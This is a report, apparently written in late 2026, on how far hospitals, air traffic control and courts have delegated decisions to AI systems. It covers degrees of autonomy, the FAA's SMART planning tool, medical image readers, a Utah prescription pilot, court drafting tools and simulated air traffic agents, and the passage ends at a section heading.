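# Delegating hospitals, air traffic control and courts to AI systems

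## What these services do and what delegating them means

Hospitals, air traffic control and courts are critical public services, meaning that people cannot easily get them elsewhere and quickly lose their lives, liberty or basic rights when the services fail. Doctors, controllers and judges make the central decisions in these services. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do parts of that work, and public authorities have begun to choose which parts to hand over and how much freedom to give the software. Most systems in use in late 2026 leave the final decision to a person, so evidence about delegating more comes largely from narrow pilots, simulations and older automation.

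### What each service decides

Hospital clinicians diagnose patients from symptoms, scans and laboratory tests, then choose a treatment, often a drug at a particular dose. They also ration care by deciding who gets the last intensive-care bed and who is well enough to go home and free one up.

Tactical control, one of the two jobs in air traffic control, keeps individual aircraft apart. A controller watches a block of airspace on radar and tells pilots by radio to turn, climb, descend or wait. Aircraft separated by less than 1,000 feet of height must typically stay at least five nautical miles apart in cruise and three near an airport. Two jets flying straight at each other at 450 knots each close a five-mile gap in 20 seconds.

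Flow management deals with the whole network, and its purpose is to keep traffic within what airports and airspace can handle. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States, and the FAA's *Traffic Management Overview* describes managers who plan two to eight hours ahead around thunderstorms, with the longest lead times for storms that close a whole region's airspace. They might cap the number of aircraft per hour that cross a line on the map. They might also impose a ground delay programme, which, as the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* explains, holds aircraft on the ground to match demand to capacity at a particular place. (Confusingly, the FAA also uses "tactical" for local flow measures with less than two hours' notice. Here, tactical control means separating aircraft and nothing else.)

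A court establishes what happened from disputed evidence, applies the law to those facts, and gives reasons for the result, except when a jury returns a verdict without explaining it.

These decisions differ in ways that matter a good deal for delegating them to AI. The table compares them, with the two air traffic jobs in separate columns because they have so little in common.

| | Treating a patient | Separating aircraft | Managing traffic flow | Deciding a case |
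|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one decision | Seconds in resuscitation, days or weeks for a slow disease | Seconds to a few minutes | Minutes to hours | Minutes for some bail hearings, months or years for a trial |
| Cost of one error | Usually one patient's health or life | Possibly hundreds of lives | Mostly delay and money, sometimes an overloaded controller | Someone's liberty, home, children or savings |
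| Can anyone reverse it? | Staff can stop a wrong drug but cannot undo a death | Yes, until the aircraft run out of distance | Largely, as managers revise the plan | An appeal can overturn the judgment but cannot give back years in prison |
| Can anyone verify the answer afterwards? | Sometimes, though nobody sees what another treatment would have done | Mostly, from the radar record | Partly, since the weather might have turned out differently | Rarely |
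| Does the person affected get reasons? | Yes, in order to consent | Not at the time: the pilot needs a clear instruction | Airlines take part in the planning | Yes, the reasons are part of the judgment |

Tasks that leave people time to check a machine's output tend to lack a clear way to score it, and vice versa. In air traffic control, radar data show how close every pair of aircraft came, so an evaluator can grade how well a system keeps them apart over a very large number of encounters. But a controller who had to study and approve each computer-generated instruction could use up the whole safety margin doing it. A judge could easily take a week to review a machine's draft judgment, but most disputes have no known correct answer to compare it with. A higher court can rule on whether the reasoning stands, and new evidence occasionally proves a verdict wrong. Medicine varies from task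 to task. A biopsy can confirm or refute a reading of a scan, but a patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered anyway.

Pilots and litigants also want different things from whoever is in charge. A pilot wants a correct instruction immediately and can ask questions after landing. Someone who loses custody of a child wants to know why, and a system that decided 99 cases in 100 correctly but couldn't explain its decisions would leave that person with no reasoning to challenge on appeal.

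Some of these differences exist within a single institution. Allocating hospital beds and managing air traffic flow both involve dividing something scarce based on an uncertain forecast, so bed allocation has more in common with flow management than with diagnosing pneumonia. The FAA considers sharing limited capacity fairly among airlines one of the hard parts of flow management, and no instrument measures whether a division was fair. The question "should AI run hospitals?" is therefore too broad, because a health authority could sensibly delegate one decision on a ward but not another.

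### What counts as delegation

Delegation means giving an AI system a function that officials or professionals performed, with some power to act. This is close to an older definition of automation. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a National Research Council expert panel's report on the American system, defines automation as a device or system that partly or fully performs a function a human operator previously carried out. The report notes that some writers apply the word to any introduction of computers. That broader usage would include three things that are better kept separate from delegation.

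Digitisation changes the medium but leaves the same people making the same decisions, as when a hospital replaces paper charts with electronic records or a court accepts documents online. The boundary between digitisation and delegation is a little blurry. A radar display that greys out aircraft it calculates to be irrelevant partly determines what the controller will notice, and the National Research Council panel counted that kind of filtering as automation of information.

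Outsourcing differs from delegating to an AI system because it moves the work to other people. When a hospital sends its scans to a private radiology firm, the people who read them hold licences, can answer questions about a particular scan and can lose their jobs. Delegating to AI often involves outsourcing too, because a hospital that delegates scan-reading to an AI system will probably buy the system from a company.

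The third is software that follows fixed rules, such as a pharmacy program that blocks any dose above a listed maximum. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, describes a growing practice of "rules as code", in which governments publish a machine-readable version of their rules alongside the ordinary legal text. Such software can act without human involvement and can do damage. But a person chose each rule in advance, and when the result is wrong, an auditor can find the line of code that caused it.

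Developers train a model by giving it many examples and using a mathematical procedure to adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Because nobody writes the rules, a model trained on labelled chest X-rays may detect disease from patterns its developers cannot describe, which makes its mistakes hard to foresee.

A large language model is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train it further to follow instructions. It can summarise a patient's notes or draft a court judgment, but it can also write fluent text that is false.

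An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent arranging a patient's discharge might read the record, order the drugs, book a follow-up appointment and write to the family doctor. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers use the term, reports that language models have given agents new forms of autonomy, but that most agents are still not fully autonomous.

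### Four degrees of delegation

AI systems can have different degrees of autonomy, and four levels are enough to describe them for most purposes. A system that works out the dose of a blood thinner can illustrate these levels.

1. It advises. The system displays a suggested dose, and the doctor writes the prescription.
2. It drafts a decision. The system writes the prescription, which takes effect when the doctor signs.
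3. It acts unless a person stops it. The prescription goes to the pharmacy in ten minutes unless the doctor cancels it.
4. It acts alone. The prescription goes to the pharmacy.

If the doctor is busy with somebody else, the patient waits for the drug under the draft arrangement, which requires the doctor's signature, but gets it under the veto arrangement, where the order goes ahead unless the doctor cancels it.

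These steps condense a much older scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risks of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, traces the idea to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea machines remotely. The National Research Council panel printed a version that runs from a computer offering no help (level 1) to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human (level 10). Advising corresponds roughly to levels 2 to 4, at which the computer offers options or narrows them down. Drafting is level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and acting unless stopped is level 6, where the human has a limited time to object. Levels 7 to 10 all fall under acting alone, a grouping that hides whether the computer reports what it did always, on request, when it decides to, or never.

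*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made the most important refinement. It splits the work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. A system might collect radar data and predict conflicts on its own, but leave the controller to choose which aircraft to turn. The label "highly automated" is therefore a poor guide to who is deciding. The four degrees above describe the last two functions, selecting and implementing.

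Two years earlier, the National Research Council panel had recommended a similar mixture for air traffic control. It wanted high levels of automation for gathering and presenting information, and for decisions with little uncertainty or risk. Its example of an easy case was passing an aircraft to the next controller. Sending a computer's instruction to a cockpit was harder, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. For risky tasks, the panel wanted automation to do no more than suggest a preferred option, and would consider higher levels only if the design kept operators alert and their skills intact. It preferred that controllers carry out suggestions by hand or voice, because that would push them to review each one. The panel was writing about conventional software in 1998. Its advice is still useful on how people work alongside machines, but it doesn't show how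 well a current model would do the task.

Researchers have since rebuilt the scale for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch. Its main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability, and it illustrates this by showing how the same agent would handle the same research request with the user in each of five roles. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) takes a related approach, scoring autonomy from an agent's code. If autonomy is separate from capability, a test showing that a system beats doctors at dosing does not settle how much autonomy a hospital should give it. The hospital could limit an excellent system to advising or, more worryingly, let a mediocre one act alone.

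### The case for and the case against

Supporters of delegation usually start with staff shortages. The OECD cites a projected shortage of 3.5 million health workers in its member countries by 2030, which AI might help ease, and expects that AI could give health professionals more time for care. For courts, the argument is about backlogs. A correct judgment that arrives years late may be worth little to the person who needed it, and software can work through routine cases at low cost. In air traffic control, the problem is limited capacity. Short delays cost airlines heavily because their margins are thin, and the National Research Council panel already expected forecast traffic growth to make this worse.

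Human weakness is another argument for delegation. The same panel listed things that skilled controllers do badly, including watching for rare events, projecting several flight paths forward, and holding information in memory while solving a problem. A supporter would add that patients and litigants also deal with tired professionals, and that a machine should be compared with the service people actually get.

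Opponents doubt that the promised savings will arrive, or that anyone will check. The OECD, which is broadly hopeful about AI in government, warns that hype and demands for cost savings may push authorities to automate too fast. It finds that careful evaluation lags well behind adoption, and that the more thorough studies point to many unforeseen and sometimes adverse effects alongside efficiency gains. It also warns that officials who no longer deal with the public directly may lose touch with the people they serve.

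*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that people give up more control as a system becomes more autonomous, and that risk rises with each level of autonomy. The National Research Council panel worried that the operators who remain would lose skills they no longer used and respond more slowly when the machine failed.

Delegation also raises the question of consent. Research reviewed by the OECD suggests that people accept AI more readily in general services, such as public safety, than in services that concern them individually, where they want a say in whether AI plays any part in the decision. Air traffic control seems to belong to the first group, and cancer diagnoses and custody rulings to the second.

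Part of this disagreement is about how much is delegated. Someone who praises AI for saving a doctor's time may have a drafting tool in mind, and someone alarmed by lost control may be thinking of a system that acts alone, in which case both could be right. But the argument from cost also favors delegating more. If a doctor or judge must read every draft properly, much of their expensive time is still needed, and the easiest way to save it is to let the system act without waiting for them.

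## How much has been handed to AI so far

Nearly all of the best-known AI systems in air traffic control, hospitals and courts only advise people or draft something for a person to approve. The clearest exceptions are systems that read medical images, each of which answers a single question. One American state is trying to go further by delegating some prescribing to AI.

### Air traffic

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI planning tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. On 10 November it extended the tool to all 22 of the centres that manage high-altitude traffic over the United States. The developer, Air Space Intelligence, is a Boston company that had already sold similar software to airlines for their flight dispatchers. The $875 million that news reports often give as SMART's price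 is the value of a 12-year contract that, according to ExecutiveGov, also covers a platform called Flow Management Data and Services. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes this platform as the new backbone of the FAA's national command centre and SMART as an enhancement within it, so the price of SMART alone is unclear.

SMART uses about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, runway closures, flight paths and the number of controllers on duty. It forecasts where aircraft will be, how much traffic each part of the system can handle, and where traffic will exceed capacity. It then recommends different routes or departure times. Suppose storms are about to cut the capacity of one block of airspace from 40 aircraft an hour to 25, and airlines have scheduled 35. The software might recommend holding some of the surplus ten at the gate for 15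 minutes and sending the others around the storms.

The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* says the tool will identify "potential conflicts before they occur". The conflicts that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford talks about are scheduling conflicts, where more flights are planned for a runway or stretch of airspace than it can handle, rather than aircraft getting too close to each other. SMART works on them hours, days or even weeks ahead, mostly before the aircraft have left the gate. The fact sheet calls the tool a "planning layer" and says controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. According to Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, the FAA also says that SMART feeds no information directly into the air traffic control system. A bad recommendation could still make a controller's job harder by sending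 too many aircraft into one sector.

Several people handle SMART's advice before it affects a flight. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The centre sends them to the local facility, where managers accept or reject them. In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, the FAA has automated much of the gathering and analysis of information but left the choice of action to people.

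The results so far are thin. The FAA says SMART helped change the routes of 180 flights between 21 September and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and a little under 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That comes to fewer than four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time saved in total. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) points out that the agency did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with. The agency also gave no figure for how often local facilities accept a recommendation. If managers reject most recommendations, the tool is doing little, and if they accept nearly all of them, someone should check how carefully they are reviewing them.

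The speed of the expansion is harder to defend than the design. In August, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the rollout would proceed in stages and finish in spring 2027. The FAA also planned a 90-day evaluation, but SMART went nationwide after 50 days. On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the agency to suspend the first rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that, according to officials, phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion. But on 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive proof of validation. They asked what would keep traffic moving if the software failed, and cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace.

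Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, had objected from the start. In a statement quoted in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, he said the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs" and described SMART as a system that lives depend on. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, replied that the system never makes a decision and that much of the scepticism comes from people who haven't seen it work. Buckendorf is right about what SMART does, and Beyer's description fits tactical control much better than flow management. Beyer's complaint that the system is unproven is stronger, because a company's assurance that people remain in charge is not evidence that the forecasts are good.

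House Democrats have also warned that AI could "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to iAfrica's *FAA's New AI Air Traffic Tool Faces Scrutiny After US Ground Stop*. Hallucination usually means a language model producing fluent but false statements, and Davis reports that SMART uses predictive rather than generative AI. A predictive model's errors are wrong forecasts that look as precise as correct ones, such as a storm expected to clear at three o'clock that stays until five.

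The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, neither endorsed nor criticized the tool. In a statement carried by WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the union said that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not speak to the tool's effect on the workforce. The union's lack of involvement matters even though the tool is meant for traffic managers, because controllers handle whatever traffic the plan sends them and would be among the first to notice if the plan was wrong.

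Three days after the national expansion, a communications failure stopped flights across the country. The FAA ruled out SMART, the new AI, which many people had suspected. Bedford told Congress that the trouble began with a contractor's attempts to install a router on a faulty fibre-optic line (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). The contractor instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router.

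Michael McCormick of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University says that no other country has a working tool of this kind, although iAfrica reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, is testing one. Nobody appears to have delegated the job of keeping airliners apart to an AI system in live service. Project Bluebird, a British research programme, is working on this in simulation.

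### Hospitals and clinics

Medicine has handed more to AI than air traffic control has, but only in narrow tasks. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which checks for damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, it gives no diagnosis. No doctor has to interpret the images, so the system makes the referral decision alone. It doesn't choose a treatment or check for other eye diseases.

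Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites and published the results in 2018. It detected 87% of the patients who had more than mild retinal disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 91% of those who didn't. But many people with diabetes never get the annual eye examination that doctors recommend, and without the software they might not be tested at all. Retinal disease also tends to progress slowly, so the next screening may catch what the last one missed.

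ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report on some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports on an X-ray only when it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal, and sends the rest to a person. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, about 99%, whereas the radiologists' original reports had caught roughly 72%. It achieved this by sending most of the normal X-rays to radiologists too. It cleared only 120 normal X-rays, 7.8% of the whole set, so a hospital using it this way would still need radiologists for about nine X-rays in ten.

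Both products deal with patients who mostly turn out to be fine, or at least not in immediate danger. Renewing a prescription is different because the patient will take a drug as a result. In Utah, a start-up called Doctronic is running a pilot in which an AI system handles renewals for 192 drugs. The patient identifies the medicine they need, and the system checks their prescription history and asks the kind of questions a doctor would ask. It then either recommends renewal or passes the request to a physician. It cannot start a patient on a new drug, and the list excludes controlled substances such as opioid painkillers.

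Utah agreed not to enforce certain rules about who may prescribe against the company during the pilot, because they would have hindered the software from renewing prescriptions. The state created the scheme that allows such agreements in 2024, partly to learn from the results before writing permanent law. In the first phase, the software only drafts renewals, and a physician reviews each one before it takes effect. In later phases, the software sends renewals to the pharmacy and physicians check them afterwards. It would then be acting alone, since a later review can't stop a prescription from being issued.

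According to the state's own document on the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28% to a physician, and the reviewers judged 69% of those escalations to be warranted. At these rates, for every 100 requests, physicians would disagree with six or seven recommended renewals and judge eight or nine escalations unnecessary.

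The unnecessary escalations waste some time but are otherwise harmless. The disputed renewals are more worrying, because in a later phase they would have gone to the pharmacy. How serious they are depends on why the physicians disagreed. One might have wanted a blood test first and another might have spotted a dangerous interaction, but both count equally in an agreement rate. Doctors disagree with each other about renewals too, so a fair test would also have a second group of doctors review the same files and measure how often they differ from the first.

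The reviewers were also the company's own physicians. This is a problem even if they were honest, because Doctronic has a commercial interest in a high agreement rate, and people who work for a company may come to share its view of which cases are easy. A reviewer who sees the system's recommendation before forming an opinion may also lean towards it. Reviews by independent doctors who hadn't seen the system's answer would be much better evidence.

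The sample is also small. A few hundred cases can show roughly how often physicians agree, but they provide very little evidence about rare and serious harm. If a fault injured one patient in every thousand, 300 renewals would have about a 74% chance of containing no injuries. The five-month results are an encouraging sign that the system isn't reckless, but they don't come close to showing that physicians can safely stop checking first.

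### Courts

Court systems have mostly bought help with reading and writing. The company Learned Hand makes software that writes case memos and draft orders for judges and their staff. The Superior Courts of Los Angeles and Riverside counties in California have been piloting it. A judge remains responsible for deciding the matter and signs the order, so this is the second degree.

The parties to a case might never learn that a judge used AI. California's 2025 court rules on generative AI require disclosure when a work that a court releases to the public is entirely AI-generated. Under a separate standard, judges need only consider disclosing AI use in their judicial work. A judge who edits and signs an AI draft therefore seems to have no duty to tell the parties. Supporters can fairly point out that judges don't disclose which paragraphs a law clerk wrote either. But litigants know that clerks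 exist and roughly how they work, so they can at least suspect that a clerk misread a document. If the software leaves an inconvenient argument out of its memo, the losing party may have no reason to look for that kind of mistake.

As with SMART, it would help to know how often the person with the final say departs from the AI's output. No such figure for the California pilots appears to be public. It would be hard to interpret anyway, since a judge might leave a draft unchanged because it is right or because 40 more are waiting.

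The American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes outside court, introduced what it calls an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes that the parties have agreed to settle on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, lets the parties check the summary, then assesses the merits and drafts an award. The name somewhat overstates the system's role, since a human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final decision.

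The choice of disputes is sensible because there is no hearing, so nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying. Construction cases also often depend on a contract, some invoices and a schedule. Both sides have to opt in. A criminal defendant or a parent in a custody case has no such choice, so success in arbitration would be weak evidence for using the same tool in a public court. It would be better evidence of the drafts' quality, especially if the association published how often its arbitrators changed the outcome.

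China uses AI in its courts on a much larger scale. In 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court introduced a system built on a large language model that covers 85 steps in handling a case, from filing to drafting documents. The Supreme People's Court, however, stated in a December 2022 opinion that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, that judges may choose whether to use its help, and that they are responsible for the judgment.

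Formally, this puts Chinese courts at the first and second degrees. In practice, whether the AI advises or decides depends on what happens to a judge who ignores its advice. The *South China Morning Post* reported in July 2022 that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. The opinion issued five months later, by contrast, lets judges choose whether to use AI. If a court did work as the newspaper described, the judge would still hold the power to decide, but disagreeing with the system would take extra work, and under a heavy caseload that could matter more than the formal rule.

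Brazil's courts have had around 80 million cases pending in recent years, which gives them a clear motive to use AI. In 2018 the Supreme Federal Court began developing a system called Victor to sort incoming appeals by matching them to legal questions that the court has already marked as having general importance. In late 2024 the court introduced MARIA, a generative system that drafts summaries and reports and makes a first analysis of some complaints. A sorting error could match an appeal to the wrong legal question, so the people who check the sorting have some influence over the outcome.

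The National Council of Justice, which oversees the Brazilian judiciary, adopted rules in 2025 that require human supervision of AI and let judges choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped write it. In 2023, the council had opened an inquiry into a federal judge whose decision cited precedents that a chatbot had made up. Somebody had used the chatbot to help draft the decision. The arrangement was formally the second degree, but the judge signed the decision with the false citations still in it.

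Estonia has no AI judge, although it is often described as using one to decide small claims. The story goes back to a 2019 article in *Wired*, which reported that Estonia was designing an AI system to rule on disputes worth less than €7,000. Other outlets repeated it, and over time the plan came to be described as a working court. In a 2022 statement titled *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, the Estonian Ministry of Justice denied that it was developing an AI to replace human judges, either for small claims or for court proceedings generally, and said that the public sector had never had such a project or even the ambition. The ministry was looking at automating procedural steps, including orders for payment, a procedure for collecting debts. Estonia has not tested AI judging, so it can't be cited as evidence that AI judging works.

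### Where the systems stand

| System | Degree | Who makes the final decision | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Advises | Managers at the local air traffic facility | No control of aircraft, no separation |
| LumineticsCore | Acts alone | The software, on whether to refer | One eye disease, no treatment |
| ChestLink | Acts alone on X-rays it clears | The software for those, a radiologist for the rest | Cannot report an abnormality by itself |
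| Doctronic in Utah | Drafts in the first phase, with a plan to act alone later | A physician in the first phase | Renewals only, 192 drugs |
| Learned Hand in California | Drafts | A judge | Cannot issue an order |
| AI arbitrator | Drafts | A human arbitrator | Construction disputes on documents alone, with consent |
| Chinese courts | Advises and drafts | A judge | May not decide in a judge's place |
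| Brazil's Supreme Federal Court | Advises and drafts | Judges, with staff checking | Requires human supervision |

Two of the eight systems now act alone, and Utah's would too if it moved past its first phase. None uses the third degree, in which the system acts unless someone stops it. This is slightly surprising, since a veto seems like a natural compromise between speed and control. It may be unattractive in practice because the institution still has to pay someone to watch, and a person watching a stream of mostly correct decisions will struggle to catch the wrong one.

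The two image readers reached the fourth degree by doing only a small part of a doctor's job. Each examines one kind of picture and chooses from a few possible outputs. ChestLink passes uncertain X-rays to a person, and LumineticsCore refers the patients it flags to a specialist. Their developers could also test them against a reference standard before anyone relied on them, which is much harder to do with a draft judgment. Utah's pilot also hands over doubtful cases, but it covers 192 drugs and patients can be unusual in many more ways, so it is a bigger step than it looks. For the systems in the table used in air traffic control and the courts, a person still makes every final decision, and the public figures don't show how often that person overrules the system.

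## Performing a task and running a service

When someone claims that an AI system is as good as a doctor or an air traffic controller, they could mean three things. Test accuracy is how often the system gives the right answer to a prepared question, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. Benefit in use is whether people end up better off when a service uses the system. Researchers can measure this benefit only by comparing real services with and without the system, as the Swedish MASAI trial did for breast screening. Running the service means doing all of its work throughout a working day, including handling unplanned exceptions, handovers between staff, and conflicting demands.

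Success in one of these senses doesn't guarantee success in the next. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Language models working alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group without them. Much of the models' knowledge was lost in their conversations with users. The patients were invented, so even a good result would not have shown that anyone's health improved.

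### An exam for air traffic agents

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. It develops software agents for tactical control, and all its published tests so far have been in simulation.

The agents work in a digital twin, a computer model that draws on data from the real system it represents. Pepper, Keane and colleagues built the twin from records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 (*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, 2026). The records give each aircraft's position about every six seconds, along with its flight plan, the controllers' instructions and the weather. A researcher puts an agent in charge of one or more of the 32 sectors that the London Area Control Centre handles. Each aircraft follows its recorded path until it enters a sector the agent controls,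 and from then on a simulator calculates its movements from the agent's instructions.

Those instructions, called clearances, are the ones controllers commonly use: fly a heading, climb or descend to a level, go straight to a waypoint, change speed, contact the next sector. A simple program simulates the pilot, and researchers can make it respond late or misinterpret clearances. The agent receives a wind forecast, but the simulated aircraft fly through a "true" wind that the agent can't see.

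The twin is probabilistic, so the same clearance doesn't always produce the same flight. A standard model called BADA predicts a single climb or descent profile for each type of aircraft. Pepper and colleagues replaced its figures for airspeed, thrust and drag with random values based on patterns in the recorded flights, so two Boeing 737s can descend at different rates. Without this variation, an agent might memorize the flights in its training data, and a safety test would leave out unlikely but possible slow climbs.

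The twin can also produce a single best prediction. For 737-800s descending in one week of July 2019, its predicted rate of descent was off by an average of 566 feet per minute, a big improvement on BADA's 1,009. But an error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would still exceed the 1,000-foot vertical separation between aircraft.

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, tested two agents on an adapted version of the simulator exam that NATS sets its trainees at the end of a five-month basic course. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon repeatedly adjusts candidate plans, searching for routes and heights that keep every aircraft safe and get it to its exit efficiently. Neither is a language model, and Hawk is closer to rule-based software than to a trained model.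 The project has also trained agents through trial and error in the simulator, but the published grades don't cover them.

Each agent controlled a fictional sector called Medway for three half-hour runs, in scenarios outside its practice exercises. An instructor watched each run and graded four competencies on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then read the reports and marked each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, a candidate had to be satisfactory in all four.

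| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

To check how reliable the instructors' judgement was, the team measured how far they agreed with each other. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This is much better than chance, but a borderline candidate could plausibly do better with one instructor than another. The instructors were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring people.

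Coordination means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height. In January, Hawk missed the agreed height three times. One aircraft was so far off that two other sectors above became involved, and Hawk did not have it circle as it descended. The assessor also found that Hawk did not plan far enough ahead. The developers changed Hawk's rules so that it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner, and in August every aircraft left the sector at the agreed height.

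In an interview for *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, an association of air traffic control providers, NATS researcher Richard Cannon gave another reason for the first failures. The team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and the agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon concluded that the agent's logic was sound and the problem was processing power. He may well be right, and faster code could fix it. But a controller has to find a plan before the aircraft run out of room, so an agent that needs extra time to plan well isn't yet doing the job.

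The assessors failed both agents on safety, although neither let any two aircraft get too close. The agents had not *ensured* separation, which trainees must do from the beginning. Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards another that is crossing its path. A controller could clear it to climb straight through the other's level because it is forecast to pass well ahead. Or the controller could stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and allow the rest once the two have passed. Both plans would probably work, but if the radio fails or the aircraft climbs slowly, only the second is still safe without another instruction. Hawk's assessor noted six failures of this kind and one unsafe clearance.

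This complicates the idea that radar records make air traffic control easy to score. Judged only by the distance between aircraft, both agents had a perfect record in these runs. The instructors could see that some of that record depended on the forecasts turning out right, and 90 minutes of simulated traffic left very little time for bad luck to affect the result.

Working controllers had similar doubts. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector. Hawk treated one aircraft as a hazard because another was catching up with it at 12 knots, a rate that takes five minutes to close one mile. In another case, Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have gone back to navigating for itself, and the controllers said "we don't understand why it's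 still being vectored". They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. These preliminary findings suggest that Hawk could be too cautious about a harmless situation and not cautious enough about a risky one, so a single setting for caution wouldn't fix both problems.

Hawk came close to passing an exam that marks the end of basic training. A human trainee who passes must still complete advanced training and qualify on a particular sector before controlling it. Pepper and colleagues are therefore being generous when they write that current agents are nearing human performance in routine scenarios.

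### What the exam left out

Carvell and colleagues removed communication and human factors from the exam and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. This was sensible for a first test of conflict-solving, but it left out much of what a control room needs to function.

For *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter and Rouncefield observed two British operations rooms and interviewed controllers. Controllers belong to teams called watches, whose members regularly share shifts and learn each other's habits. Controllers may take shortcuts in handing over aircraft when they work beside a familiar, experienced colleague, which gets flights through faster. They spell everything out when the colleague has only just qualified. They also notice when a neighbour is overloaded and adjust how they hand over traffic. They learn which odd situations cause errors in their software,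 and check one tool against another when something looks wrong.

An agent could pass every part of the adapted exam without doing any of this. It might send a properly separated stream of aircraft to a colleague who is already dealing with an emergency. The tests also mostly leave out emergencies, because researchers still have to set up radio failures and sudden losses of cabin pressure in the twin by hand.

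The project planned a shadow trial for 2026 to get closer to live operations. As Karp and Iannotta described it in *Aerospace America*, a one-way feed would carry live flight data out of the London control centre at Swanwick. An agent would send instructions to digital copies of the aircraft, and researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. In an earlier rehearsal using historical traffic, an agent handled a sector over London while human controllers ran the one above it.

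As of November 2026, no report that the trial took place appears to have been published. In January, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) still listed it as an aim in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*. They said that the capability to handle live data was under development, and did not yet claim to have shown that the twin was accurate enough for its intended uses. In March, NATS's *Project Bluebird* web page did not mention a completed trial, and neither do the two November papers on controllers' trust. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical scenario in which an agent passes the exam and then advises a controller on live traffic, but the real agent is still in simulation. NATS (2026) did put the twin to practical use in autumn 2025, to assess people applying to become controllers.

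A shadow trial would be a real advance because the agent would face live weather and traffic, but it has a limit that better engineering can't remove. If the controller turns a flight left and the agent would have turned it right, the outcome of the right turn can only be simulated. The more the agent's decisions differ from the controller's, the more the trial's result depends on the simulator.

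### Fewer errors in Nairobi

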